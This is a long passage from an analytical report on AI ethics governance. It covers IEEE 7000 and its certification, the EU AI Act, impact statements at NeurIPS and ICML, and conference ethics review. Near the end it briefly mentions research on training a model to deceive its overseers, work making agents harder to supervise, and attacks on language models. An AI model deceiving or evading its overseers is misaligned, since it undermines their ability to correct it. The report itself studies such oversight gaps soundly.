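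| IEEE 7005-2021 | How employers handle data about their employees |
| IEEE 7010-2020 | Assessing a system's effects on human well-being |

IEEE 7005 is the closest to the concerns of the IFAC and IFIP committees on work. IEEE 7001 is the most like an ordinary technical standard, because it defines numbered levels of transparency for different groups, such as users and accident investigators, and an assessor can check a system against those levels.

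### How IEEE 7000 works

IEEE 7000 is the most ambitious of the series because it applies to almost any system. IEEE's Computer Society set up the project in 2016, according to *Value-based Engineering for Ethics by Design* (2020), and it took five years. Spiekermann and Winkler explain the method in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (2022). Both belonged to the working group, and Sarah Spiekermann, a professor in Vienna, was its vice-chair.

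An organisation first has to commit time, money and support from its top managers, and it appoints a "Value Lead", who knows enough ethics and engineering to guide the project. One of Spiekermann and Winkler's examples is an app that tracks customers' positions inside a fashion shop with many older customers. The team building it would work as follows:

1. It describes how the app will be used and names everyone it will affect, such as customers and sales staff.
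2. It asks representatives of these groups three questions, each taken from a moral theory. What good and harm would the app do if many people used it? How would it change its users' character in the long run? Which of their own principles do the team members want to preserve in society? Where a culture has its own ethical tradition, the team can add a fourth question from it.
3. It groups the answers under core values, such as helpfulness and privacy. Each has "value qualities", the concrete forms it takes. Quick access to staff is a quality of helpfulness, for example. The team then fills gaps in the list from law and philosophy, because customers rarely think of every aspect of privacy.
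4. The organisation's leaders and the stakeholders' representatives rank the values. They must consider whether the system is good for society, whether it uses people merely as a means, and whether the ranking respects existing ethical guidelines.
5. The team turns each value quality into an "ethical value requirement", which says what the system or the organisation must achieve.
6. It lists the threats that could stop the app from meeting each requirement, and chooses a control against each one. If the risks are high, it also estimates how likely and how harmful each threat is, and records the risk that remains.
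7. It enters the whole chain in a Value Register, checks the finished app against it and keeps monitoring the app in use.

For privacy, the chain might look like this:

| Step | Entry in the Value Register |
|---|---|
| Core value | Privacy |
| Value quality | Informed consent |
| Requirement | Customers can consent easily, with information that a layperson understands |
| Threshold | 18 of 20 customers over 65 can correctly say what the app records |
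| Threat | Customers press "agree" without reading a long notice |
| Control | One short screen in large type, with tracking off until the customer agrees |
| Test | Show 20 customers the screen, then ask them what the app records |

The value, the quality and the requirement follow Spiekermann and Winkler, and the other entries are illustrative. If only 12 customers answer correctly, the control has failed and the team has to redesign it. Some requirements fall outside the software. For example, a button that summons staff helps only if the shop employs enough people to answer it.

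Spiekermann and Winkler advise against starting from a ready-made list of values. One group of students read such a list and concluded that privacy was the app's main ethical problem. Another group, which had not read it, visited the shop and talked to older customers, who cared more about getting help and would share their location in return. This is a good argument for talking to users, but because only the second group did so, the comparison can't show that the list caused their different conclusions.

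### Trials and certificates

Spiekermann's group tested the method in several case studies. For a telemedicine start-up in Vienna, students found 54 ways the platform could harm people's values and 63 ways it could promote them. Across three studies, the method uncovered ten times as many potential harms as ordinary development did. UNICEF also tried it on Yoma, an online platform for young people. The platform's technical chief said the method would change 80 to 85% of how one designs a system, and that he would use it again.

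The people who developed the standard ran or reported these trials, and they mostly counted ideas. A longer list of possible harms is useful only if the team acts on it, and the telemedicine case gives some reason to doubt that teams will. The company had already settled its business purpose, which its managers were reluctant to change in response to the findings. Nobody followed users to see whether the finished products were better for them.

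IEEE's certification scheme is separate from the standard. It began in 2018 as a programme for autonomous systems and now operates as CertifAIEd. Euro Security's *TÜV SÜD issues certificate for ethically responsible Artificial Intelligence applications to Digicust* traces its criteria to IEEE 7000-2021. The standard can't be their only source, since Business Wire carried IEEE's announcement that the first phase was complete in February 2020, before IEEE had published the standard. Unlike the standard, the scheme has assessors examine a product on up to four fixed subjects (transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy), leaving out any they consider irrelevant. This approach is much closer to the ready-made list that Spiekermann and Winkler warned against, but it also makes products easier to compare.

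The first real trial was at Wiener Stadtwerke, which runs Vienna's public transport and energy supply. Its evidence file was about 150 pages long and included technical documents, screenshots, organisation charts and meeting minutes, according to slides in Digital Austria's *AI Policy Forum* (2022). In November 2021 IEEE announced that the City of Vienna was the first city to earn the mark. In 2024 the testing company TÜV SÜD certified software from Digicust, a private firm, after a process that took about a year.

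The scheme has trained far more assessors than it has publicised certificates. In late 2024 IEEE reported 167 authorised assessors in 28 countries (Silicon Canals' *IEEE Standards Association Announces Joint Specification V1.0*). IEEE keeps a registry of certified products, but its promotional pages name only Vienna as a certified customer and give no total. Vienna sought the mark for its own system. A city that refused to buy software without a certificate would force suppliers to obtain one, as boiler makers must follow ASME's code.

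In 2026 IEEE added a cheaper option, in which a licensed assessor reviews a product and the company can then pay $499 a year to list it as "assessed with IEEE CertifAIEd". IEEE states that such a review does not meet the requirements for certification, but a customer who sees the logo could easily miss the difference.

### IEEE's standards and the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives legal effect to certain standards, but IEEE cannot issue them itself. Companies that sell high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, must meet broad requirements on subjects such as data quality and human oversight. If they follow a "harmonised standard", regulators presume that they comply with the requirements it covers. Only the three recognised European standards bodies can produce a harmonised standard, and they do so at the European Commission's request.

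In *AI Watch*, a report by the Commission's research centre, Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023) compared IEEE's standards and certification criteria with the proposed law. They found several highly relevant, identified parts that could fill gaps, and recommended ways to adopt them.

In May 2023 the Commission gave the job to two of the European bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Their joint committee, JTC 21, works with the AI committee of the worldwide bodies ISO and IEC (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, 2026). The work has been slow. *Harmonised Standards for the European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a brief from Ireland's computing society, ICS, mentions trouble agreeing even on what the law's requirements cover.

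By 2026 neither the 7000 series nor a CertifAIEd mark gave a company the presumption of compliance. ISO had adopted IEEE 7000 as an international standard in 2022, but through its software engineering committee, not the AI committee that works with JTC 21. Neither CEN nor ISO had yet adopted IEEE's newer specification for assessing trustworthy AI, according to the certification vendor AI CERTs. ISO and IEC have their own guidance on ethical and societal concerns, ISO/IEC 22443, which appears in a Luxembourg government list of standards for the Act, published by Portail Qualité.

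IEEE says in its marketing that CertifAIEd "aligns with" the Act. A company may well save work by reusing its certification documents, but it would still have to prove to regulators that it complies with the law. Engineers often sit on several committees, so IEEE's material could also have influenced the European drafts without being adopted whole, though that influence would be hard to trace.

### Vagueness, company influence and cost

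Critics such as the philosopher Brent Mittelstadt, writing in 2019, complain that AI ethics principles leave the difficult part, turning values into design, to somebody else. Spiekermann and Winkler quote him in support of their method. IEEE 7000 answers part of the complaint, because a team that follows it ends up with testable requirements and a record of where each came from.

Under IEEE 7000, the organisation still chooses the thresholds. One shop could require 18 of 20 customers to understand its consent screen and another only 10, and both could follow the process correctly. ASME's code, by contrast, requires the fuel to stop at a particular water level, whoever makes the boiler. Supporters of IEEE 7000 can fairly reply that no single number would suit a shop app, a voice assistant and a medical system. However, this means that customers can learn from a company's claim to follow the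 standard how it made its decisions, and much less about whether its product is safe or fair.

Companies also influence the standards themselves. Nader worried that manufacturers' engineers dominated ASME's committees, and they were the majority in P1583. Their defenders answer that the people who understand a product mostly work for the companies that make it, and Blackmun accepted that most of ASME's volunteers probably served honestly. Under IEEE 7000, company leaders rank the values, although outside stakeholders take part and the law sets limits. If a company dislikes the result, it can also change which stakeholders it invites next time.

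In spring 2025 the European committee, JTC 21, at least tried to find out who takes part by surveying its members and observers about inclusiveness. It received 146 responses. The European Trade Union Confederation reported the survey in its newsletter, so unions have a channel into AI standards that Hydrolevel's customers never had into ASME's code. Participation is still expensive for small organisations, because committees meet for years and mostly do not pay their members.

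Reading a standard can cost money too. ASME owns the copyright in everything its volunteers write for its committees, and standards bodies generally argue that sales pay for the work. *Making digital regulation work* (2025) lists "unjustifiable costs" among the problems of putting the AI Act into practice. In March 2024, the EU's highest court ruled that the public interest required access to harmonised standards on toy safety because they form part of EU law. Two groups had brought the case, one of them founded by the American campaigner Carl Malamud.

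IEEE has largely answered this objection for its own series by making its AI ethics standards free to read. Following them is still expensive. A small company would need a Value Lead, months of meetings with stakeholders and possibly a file as long as Vienna's, and it would get no legal advantage under the AI Act for doing so.

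## Impact statements at machine learning conferences

In March 2018, a group of computer scientists within ACM proposed that peer reviewers for conferences and journals ask every author to consider the harm their technology could do. IEEE 7000, a standard published three years later, also makes people think about harm, but it is much more expensive because a company that follows it has to pay for months of meetings.

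### The proposal of 2018

ACM's Future of Computing Academy made the proposal, with Brent Hecht of Northwestern University as first author. Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021) complained in *It's Time to Do Something*, a reissue of their original post, that computing papers describe the good a technology will do and leave out the harm. They compared this to doctors writing about a treatment's benefits and ignoring its side effects.

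Under their rule, reviewers would insist that a paper discuss its likely negative effects as well as its positive ones, with references for both. One of their examples is a device that lets disabled people do something alone that used to require a paid helper. Its inventor would have to mention that the helper might lose the job and the user might lose companionship. Reviewers could start by asking about harms that the press had already covered widely.

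Hecht and colleagues did not want conferences to reject papers that would do more harm than good. They wanted researchers who wrote such papers to suggest laws or further research that could reduce the harm. They also wanted employers to hold a habit of choosing harmful projects against a researcher in decisions about jobs and tenure, as they do with plagiarism. Apart from advice to be very critical of harmful grant proposals, this was the only penalty in the plan, and no conference could impose it.

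They also predicted that some authors would copy stock phrases from one paper to the next, but thought even this would be better than the usual silence.

### What NeurIPS asked for in 2020

Two years later the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) adopted a version of the idea. Its *Call For Papers* (2020) required every submission to include a statement of the work's ethical aspects and future consequences for society, both good and bad. NeurIPS received more than 9,400 submissions that year.

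NeurIPS (2020) told authors in an FAQ that the statement did not count towards the eight-page limit. Authors whose work was very theoretical could write that a statement was not applicable. The organisers gave everyone else sentence openings to complete, one each for benefits, negative consequences and what might happen if the system failed. They promised not to reject any paper solely because of its statement.

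Reviewers had to say whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact, answering yes, no or only partially. NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) did not define "adequately", and told reviewers to base the overall score on the paper's contributions. A separate question let them flag ethical concerns, which could lead to rejection. A careless statement in an otherwise unobjectionable paper would therefore lead to little more than a critical comment in a review. Hecht's group had wanted reviewers to insist on a proper discussion.

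Researchers disagreed about the rule as soon as NeurIPS announced it. According to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), Roger Grosse of Toronto's Vector Institute complained that it would lead to "trivialization of important issues". Deborah Raji of the AI Now Institute supported it because companies turn machine learning research into products quickly, so researchers need to think early about how others will use their work.

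### What authors wrote

In *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. The average statement was 169 words long, about seven sentences, and half were no longer than 138 words. The shortest was "Not applicable".

To find out how many authors had opted out, the team treated any statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and read the other 361. It classed 185, or 10%, as opt-outs. Another 29 were ambiguous but it counted them as attempts, and 45 of the 185 were ambiguous too, so the true share lies between about 7% and 11%. Opting out depended mainly on the subject of the paper:

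| Subject area | Papers | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |

Three-quarters of the theorists wrote something even though the rules let them skip the statement, which is some evidence of goodwill. But statements in papers on computer vision, a field that includes facial recognition, averaged only 166 words, slightly below the overall mean. Statements in papers on language averaged 340 words, or 223 without the longest, which OpenAI wrote for its paper on the language model GPT-3. It covered misuse, fairness and energy use in 4,337 words, and some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on those subjects.

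Ashurst and colleagues also found that synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times in the average statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. They called this a crude measure, partly because an author can imply a benefit, for example by mentioning healthcare, without using a positive word. The most common social concerns were privacy, fairness, robustness and safety. Word counts probably overstate some of these, since "robust" and "bias" are also ordinary technical terms in machine learning.

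Priyanka Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 statements more closely, in a study that Ashurst and colleagues summarise. Of these statements, 24% mentioned bias, 21% robustness and reliability, 19% privacy, and 10% each the environment and interpretability. Only 6% mentioned labour, which the IFAC and IFIP committees had concentrated on in the 1970s. Some authors left out negative effects or denied that there were any, and some discussed only effects on their own technical field.

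Both studies covered only accepted papers, so neither describes the statements in the more than 7,000 papers that NeurIPS rejected. A statement's length and vocabulary also can't show how hard its authors thought about it.

### How authors felt about the task

Abuhamad and Rheault (2020), in *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time*, surveyed 50 researchers, 37 of whom had submitted papers that year. Most had spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% had written it without help from anyone but their co-authors. More than three-quarters believed nobody took the statements into account, and almost 90% thought it was unclear how reviewers would judge them.

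Respondents were split on whether "broader impact" was the right framing for the requirement, with 56% against. Some of those in favour said the thinking was the most valuable part. One critic wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." When asked what would have helped, 92% wanted examples of good statements.

Abuhamad and Rheault worked at Element AI, a Montreal company, and recruited respondents through mailing lists and social media. Most respondents who had spent less than an hour on the statement reported that NeurIPS had accepted their paper, although it accepted only about a fifth of submissions. The sample therefore overrepresented successful authors, and the figures are a rough guide to opinion at best. Still, the belief that statements did not count is a reasonable reading of the conference's rules.

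### From a statement to a checklist

NeurIPS required the separate statement for only one year. The next year's programme chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), wrote in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* that authors wanted more guidance on responsible research and more freedom in how they discussed it. The chairs had read the previous year's author survey, followed a workshop on the subject and consulted researchers inside and outside the field.

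Their checklist combined the social questions with others on topics such as limitations, data and code. One item asked whether the authors had discussed any potential negative societal impacts. Authors could answer "yes", "no" or "n/a", add a short justification, and put the discussion wherever it fitted best. The chairs included the checklist in the paper template so that authors would see the questions early. They also promised that a "no" would not by itself be grounds for rejection, and that reviewers would reward authors for being open about harm.

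The 2020 statement had its own space outside the page limit, but after the change any discussion of societal impacts had to fit within it. The chairs raised the limit from eight pages to nine and encouraged authors to use the extra room for societal impacts, but authors could use it for another experiment instead. Ashurst and colleagues noted this and warned that it would become harder to track what authors wrote about impacts once it no longer had to appear under one heading.

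They also saw an advantage in the new approach, because a separate section at the end can make ethics look like an afterthought. UKRI, the British research funding body, had dropped the separate impact section from its grant applications for that reason.

Some authors kept writing impact statements after NeurIPS stopped requiring them. *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews* (2022) analyses how far authors presented themselves as able to identify or reduce harm in 231 statements from the 2021 conference. An author who treats harm as somebody else's responsibility can write a long, accurate statement without considering any change to the research.

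By 2024 the checklist had grown to fifteen questions and become stricter. Authors had to justify their answers, and the organisers rejected papers without a checklist before review. The question on society again covered benefits as well as harms. A completed copy in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) includes guidelines under each question. Those for the first, on whether the abstract matches the results, warn that a "No" or "NA" "will not be perceived well by the reviewers". The question on society remained more lenient, and authors could answer "NA" for foundational research with no direct path to a harmful use.

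The NeurIPS checklist made social effects one item on a form that mostly dealt with whether experiments were sound. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025), a review of a neighbouring field, criticises NeurIPS for putting the question in a "long and tedious checklist" that does not reach readers. It argues that such forms lead researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy. Many of the music papers had no ethics statement, and many of the statements that did exist did not engage with the work's ethical implications. The review recommends a compulsory extra page, published examples, and a deadline for the statement one week before the paper is due.

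### ICML's ready-made sentence

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the field's other large general conference, required each 2024 paper to end with a separate impact statement, a format that NeurIPS had given up. The statement did not count toward the page limit. Authors who had little to say could use a standard text declaring that their work has many potential consequences for society, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML advised them to consider whether anything did need discussion, because the statement would be visible if a reviewer later flagged the paper.

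Jessica Hullman made fun of this wording in a February 2024 blog post, *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*. The sentence saves time for a theorist with nothing useful to add, and it is more honest than a paragraph of invented risks. But an author with something to hide can paste it in just as easily, and a reader can't tell the two cases apart.

Nobody seems to have published a count of the ICML papers that use the sentence, though it would be easy to do because the wording is fixed and the papers are public. Under the current rules on ICML's *Research Ethics* page, authors should do more than include the sentence when a risk is directly associated with the methods, data or application. They should make a reasonable effort to identify the risk and explain their decisions, and ICML strongly encourages them to propose ways of reducing it.

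### Answers written with AI

A chatbot can now write a fluent impact statement from an abstract in seconds. There appears to be no study of how many authors do this, but there is evidence about peer reviewers. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) estimates the share of peer review text that AI had substantially modified at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations. The share ranged from about 7% for papers on learning theory to 21% for papers on datasets and benchmarks. Those reviews date from late 2023, and the models have improved greatly since.

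Authors have at least as much reason as reviewers to use language models, since many of them dislike writing impact statements. NeurIPS does not require them to disclose this use. Its checklist has included a question on language models since 2025 but exempts writing and editing.

In 2024, NeurIPS tested a language model that commented on draft checklist answers for 234 papers whose authors had volunteered. More than 70% of survey respondents found it useful, and a similar share expected to revise their paper or answers. But some complained that it was inaccurate or too strict, and the organisers found that authors could improve its verdict by inventing justifications.

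An AI model might well list harms that a paper's authors had missed, which could make impact statements more informative to readers. But using a model to write them would defeat much of the purpose of asking authors, who were supposed to learn something from the writing. Anyone studying the statements would also no longer know whether they recorded what researchers thought.

### Arguments for and against statements

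Supporters of impact statements argue that researchers know their own methods and can see technical limits and likely uses before lawmakers do. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, add that regularly writing statements could train a generation of researchers to think about the effects of their work and choose projects accordingly. Nobody has followed researchers for long enough to find out whether it does. Supporters have stronger evidence that the statements provide a record, since the 2020 collection showed which concerns the field recognised and which, such as labour, it mostly neglected.

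Writing the statements also takes little time. If each statement took two hours, the 9,400 submissions in 2020 would have required under 19,000 hours, or about ten working years, spread over tens of thousands of authors. A rule that changed even a few harmful projects would justify that time.

Critics reply that machine learning researchers lack the training to assess social effects. Prunkl and colleagues note that it would seem odd to ask ethicists for a statement on whether an algorithm was computationally feasible. They also describe an experiment in which a British research council asked nanoscientists applying for grants to list the risks of their projects. Most applicants named minor risks such as laboratory safety, and none mentioned future effects on society. Those who went further had involved specialists from other disciplines. Hecht and colleagues answered the complaint that the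 effects of research are unpredictable by arguing that authors already predict its benefits, so they can try to predict its harms. This is a fair reply to authors who promise to cure diseases in their introductions, but it doesn't make their predictions reliable.

Hullman suggested that authors discuss harm alongside related work and cite experts who had already studied it. Researchers know how to survey a literature, and reviewers routinely notice missing citations. One reader objected that authors would cite any critical paper they could find before the deadline, and that everyone would copy the same few references. That seems likely for routine papers, but the suggestion is more promising for work on topics with a large critical literature, such as self-driving cars.

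Authors' incentives are a harder problem than their lack of knowledge. Nearly two in five papers at NeurIPS 2020 had an author from a company, and few employees want to publish a damaging account of their employer's plans. Academics also gain little from giving reviewers reasons to dislike a paper. Conferences have responded by telling reviewers to reward candour, which may help authors who fear punishment but gives nobody much reason to look for serious harm. If authors understate the risks, their statements may reassure readers who would otherwise have worried.

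### Whether a statement has changed a project

No study appears to show that writing an impact statement for NeurIPS or ICML led a team to change its research. The published studies consist of word counts, topic classifications and surveys of authors' opinions. Some respondents to the 2020 survey valued the reflection, but the survey does not report that any of them dropped an experiment, altered a dataset or held back a model.

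Timing makes such changes unlikely. Prunkl and colleagues contrast the NeurIPS statement with funding bodies and the boards that approve research on human subjects, which review research before it starts. Researchers submitting a conference paper have usually finished the work, and often begin the statement just before the deadline.

OpenAI wrote a long impact statement for GPT-3 and at first gave outsiders only controlled access to the model, but this doesn't show that the NeurIPS requirement changed its behavior. In 2019, before the requirement existed, OpenAI had already held back the full version of GPT-2, an earlier model, over fears of misuse. Joseph Redmon, who created a widely used object detection system, gave up computer vision research because of its possible uses. He said so during the argument over the new rule, but he had stopped before any conference asked him for a statement.

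Stanford University provides better evidence that asking about risks to society early can influence research. Since 2020 its Ethics and Society Review has required applicants for some of the university's AI grants to describe those risks and satisfy a panel before they receive the money. In a survey after the first year, 58% of the researchers who responded said the process had influenced their project's design. The respondents were few and were describing their own projects, and their answers reflect the panel's advice and the funding condition as well as the written statement.

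A commenter on Hullman's post proposed that NeurIPS randomly excuse half of its papers from the requirement and compare the consequences a year later. The comparison would probably find nothing, because most papers have no visible effect on society within a year and the research would already be complete by the time authors wrote their statements. A better experiment would ask a random half of research teams the questions at the start of their projects, then compare how often each half changed its data, methods or plans for release.

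## Ethics review at machine learning conferences

An impact statement gives only the authors' own view of their work. When NeurIPS introduced the statements in 2020, it also began sending a few papers to advisers for ethical review. Several other conferences have since set up similar reviews.

### From a flag to a decision

NeurIPS set up most of the present procedure in 2021. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process*, described how it worked that year, and the main steps remain the same:

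1. Any technical reviewer can flag a paper by ticking a box on the review form and choosing areas of concern from a list. So can the area chair, a senior researcher who oversees the reviews of a batch of papers.
2. Software assigns the paper to two ethics reviewers with suitable expertise. They are volunteers, and many work outside machine learning.
3. The ethics reviewers decide whether the concern is valid, look for others and judge whether the authors have done enough about them. They can recommend an extra paragraph, a new experiment, a different dataset or limits on who can get the code.
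4. The authors read the ethics reviews, which do not name the reviewers, and can reply.
5. The area chair weighs the ethics reviews along with the technical ones. Serious cases go to the ethics review chairs and the programme chairs, who run the selection of papers. They can accept the paper, accept it on condition that the authors make changes, or reject it.

Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS only advise. According to the conference's 2026 call for volunteers, the programme committee alone decides which papers to accept, and may in rare cases reject one for a gross violation of the conference's code of ethics (NeurIPS, 2026). After past rejections of this kind, it invited the authors to revise and resubmit. Under the *2024 Ethics Reviewers Guidelines*, authors do not have to resolve an ethical risk completely (NeurIPS, 2024).

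Most recommendations are also voluntary in practice. According to *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, the organisers check whether authors have followed the advice only when they accept a paper conditionally. In 2021 they conditionally accepted eight papers and eventually accepted all eight. They rejected one other paper because they thought its authors could not make the necessary changes before the deadline for final versions.

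### Flagged papers and rejections since 2020

NeurIPS has published figures on its ethics review for several years, but few on the review's results. A dash in the table marks a figure that the sources below do not give.

| Year | Submissions | Sent to ethics review | Share | Ethics reviewers | Accepted on conditions | Rejected on ethical grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 | 0.1% | – | 7 | 4 |
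| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 2.9% | 105 | 8 | 1 |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 | 4.4% | 128 | – | – |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 | 3.8% | 396 | – | – |
| 2024 | 17,491 | 958 | 5.5% | 377 | – | – |
| 2025 | 23,570 | – | – | 641 | – | – |

The 2020 results come from Prunkl and colleagues, and that year's submission count comes from NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). The 2021 row comes from Bengio and colleagues. The submissions and flags for 2022 and 2023 come from NeurIPS (2023), and the figures for 2024 and 2025 come from the conference's fact sheets, NeurIPS (2024) and NeurIPS (2025). The 2025 total also includes 1,995 papers from the separate datasets and benchmarks track, a count from NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025).

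The rows are not fully comparable. In 2020 the organisers referred a flagged paper only if its technical reviews were strong. From 2021 they sent every flagged paper to ethics review, because they wanted all authors to benefit from the advice. The 2021 row covers only the main track. Reviewers flagged ten more papers on the datasets track, and the conference rejected one of them partly for ethical reasons.

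The sources also disagree about whether papers could be rejected solely on ethical grounds in 2020. *Examining Responsibility* dates that power to 2021, but Prunkl and colleagues report that four of the 13 papers referred in 2020 were rejected. All 13 had strong technical reviews, so the four were probably rejected on ethical grounds.

For 2022, *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process*, the ethics chairs' report (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022), gives 419 flagged papers on the main track and 81 on the datasets track. The following year's report gives 362 and 112. The totals, 500 and 474, differ by about 5%, and nobody has explained the difference.

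Luccioni and colleagues confirmed ethical problems in 31 of the 81 flagged papers in the datasets track. They rated the problems as minor in two papers and serious in 25, and recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for the other four. The track's chairs made the final decisions, which the report does not include.

In 2022 only 128 of the 328 people invited agreed to review, and they would have had to write about seven reviews each if every flagged paper had received two. After an open call in 2023, the load fell to two or three reviews each.

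The 2023 chairs welcomed a drop in the share of datasets papers flagged, from 25% to 11%, as a sign that researchers were taking ethics more seriously. The overall share of papers flagged rose to a new high the next year, which counts against their view. Flag rates also depend on how reviewers understand the form.

### What reviewers flag

The main-track figures by area of concern run from 2021 to 2023. A paper can appear under more than one heading.

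| Area of concern | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, bias and fairness | 34 | 47 | 122 |
| Privacy and security, including consent | 51 | 63 | 91 |
| Inadequate evaluation of data or algorithms | 22 | 35 | 83 |
| Inappropriate applications and impact | 52 | 47 | 76 |
| Research integrity, such as plagiarism | 47 | 56 | 63 |
| Responsible research practice | 30 | 30 | 61 |
| Breach of the code of ethics | – | – | 53 |
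| Legal compliance, such as copyright | 28 | 17 | 39 |

The jump in 2023 comes partly from a change to the form. In 2022 reviewers flagged 80 papers without naming any area and chose "I don't know" for another 38, but in 2023 NeurIPS required them to name at least one area. Its report also overstates the change by dividing the 2023 counts by the 2022 total of 362 papers, so it gives bias concerns as 33.7% of flagged papers when the correct figure is 30.9%.

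The problems that Bengio and colleagues found most often in 2021 included training models on datasets that the creators had withdrawn for ethical reasons, such as Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures. Researchers also worked on generating realistic faces and voices, or on biometric surveillance, without much thought about misuse. Some attacked systems already in public use and published the method without properly warning the owners first. There were also signs that researchers had mistreated the crowd workers who labelled their data.

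### The code of ethics and dangerous capabilities

NeurIPS released a provisional code of ethics in 2022 and adopted the final one in April 2023. The current text, in the main-track handbook, NeurIPS (2026), has fairly exact rules about how researchers should work. They must pay crowd workers at least the local minimum hourly rate, ask people for consent before putting their data in a new dataset or explain why they could not, and use withdrawn datasets only to audit or criticise them.

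The rules about a paper's effects on society are looser. They cover safety, security, discrimination, surveillance, deception and harassment, the environment, human rights, and bias, and mostly ask authors to "consider" or "communicate" a risk. But NeurIPS does not accept research whose main goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits circulating work that facilitates illegal activity. For violations, NeurIPS can withdraw a paper's publication status, bar the authors from future conferences and inform their employers. The code applies to anyone who submits a paper, so NeurIPS, unlike ACM, does not need members to enforce it.

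The NeurIPS form does not list dangerous capabilities or loss of control over AI systems as areas of concern. The closest passages in the code cover technologies that could kill or injure people through use, side effects or misuse, or that could cause serious accidents. Under the code, authors should also release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards. The 2024 guidelines give autonomous weapons, misinformation and deepfakes as examples of safety and security concerns. A reviewer could use these headings to flag a paper on training a model to deceive its overseers, but nothing on the form would prompt them to.

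The organisers' own searches had a similar focus. In 2021 and 2022 they searched for terms connected with surveillance, facial recognition and biometric data to find papers that reviewers had missed. *Examining Responsibility* found that some 2021 impact statements mentioned graver risks, such as biochemical weapons and AI agents with goals that conflict with human values.

Reviewing papers one at a time would be a poor way to deal with loss of control even if the form mentioned it. In 14 of the 96 ethics reviews the study examined, the reviewer described the problem as one affecting a whole type of research, and some of these reviewers concluded that it would be unfair to reject one paper for it. One made this argument about a method for generating images, noting that the potential for misuse was not unique to it. That is fair to the authors, but if every paper adds only a little to a shared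 danger, reviewers who reason this way will never reject any of them. The same would be true of a series of papers that each made AI agents slightly harder to supervise.

### How often reviewers agree

Technical reviewers often disagree about what to flag. Of the 265 papers flagged at NeurIPS in 2021, only eight had flags from more than one reviewer. That year the conference also gave 882 papers to two independent committees to see how consistent its decisions were. One committee flagged 23 of these papers and the other 22, but both flagged only three of the same papers. Random flagging would have produced less than one match on average, so the committees agreed more often than chance would predict. But a paper that one committee flagged had only about a one in eight chance of a flag from the other.

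Ethics reviewers agreed more often than chance would predict, but not reliably. Bengio and colleagues report that at least one reviewer saw no ethical issue in 61% of the papers with two ethics reviews, and that in 42% of those cases the other reviewer did see one. The reviewers therefore disagreed on about 26% of papers with two reviews, compared with about 50% if they had answered at random in the same proportions.

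The reviewers agreed less on whether the authors had adequately acknowledged the issue. By the same calculation, they disagreed on 35% of papers, compared with the 46% expected by chance. This question determines most of the advice that authors receive, so another pair of reviewers could easily give a paper different instructions.

Many flags were also mistaken. In 2021, when two ethics reviewers read the same paper, both found no issue about 35% of the time. Some technical reviewers had flagged papers just because they disliked them, for example because the results were badly presented. Flagged papers had a 16% acceptance rate, compared with 25.6% for all papers. This doesn't show that the ethics review kept them out, because weak papers may attract more flags.

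### What authors changed

*Examining Responsibility* covers all 96 publicly available ethics reviews from 2021, which assessed 50 papers. Of these reviews, 49 recommended that the authors identify or discuss an ethical problem, and 26 recommended steps to reduce the harm. Reviewers asked authors to add material in 64 cases and to remove something in six. In one of the six, the reviewer recommended cutting experiments in which software predicted whether people were attractive.

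Authors replied to 56 of the 96 reviews, and each time they accepted at least some of the advice. One team agreed to replace Tiny Images and explained that it had used the dataset only because an earlier paper had. Ethics review probably caused this small but real change in how people did research. But the sample favours cooperative authors. It includes every accepted paper that had an ethics review, but leaves out 215 rejected papers whose authors did not choose to publish the reviews. Only 31% of all the ethics reviews submitted in 2021 received a reply.

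### Ethics committees at other conferences

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs the main conferences on language processing. Its ethics committee filters flags before assigning reviewers, which saves them from most mistaken flags. According to ACL's *2024Q3 Reports* (2024), the 2024 committee received 391 flagged papers. At least one ethics chair looked at each paper, apart from about 20 that were withdrawn or rejected early, and the chairs chose 75 for a full review. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines* report that a "huge majority" of flags come without any justification, a problem that NeurIPS also had in 2022.

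One reviewer and one chair then judged each paper together. They found no issue in one, minor issues in 24 and major issues in 27, and recommended rejecting four. ACL authors receive their reviews before deciding whether to submit the paper to a particular conference. They submitted only one of those four to ACL 2024, which rejected it. The other three could still be submitted elsewhere. Authors submitted seven of the papers with major issues, and ACL accepted three, partly because of the authors' replies.

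Attacks on language models were one of the committee's three main themes, so its work came closer to addressing dangerous capabilities than the NeurIPS categories do. The committee recommended that researchers tell a company about a weakness in its product before publishing and give it time to fix the problem. This advice covers how researchers disclose an attack, but not whether they should have developed it.

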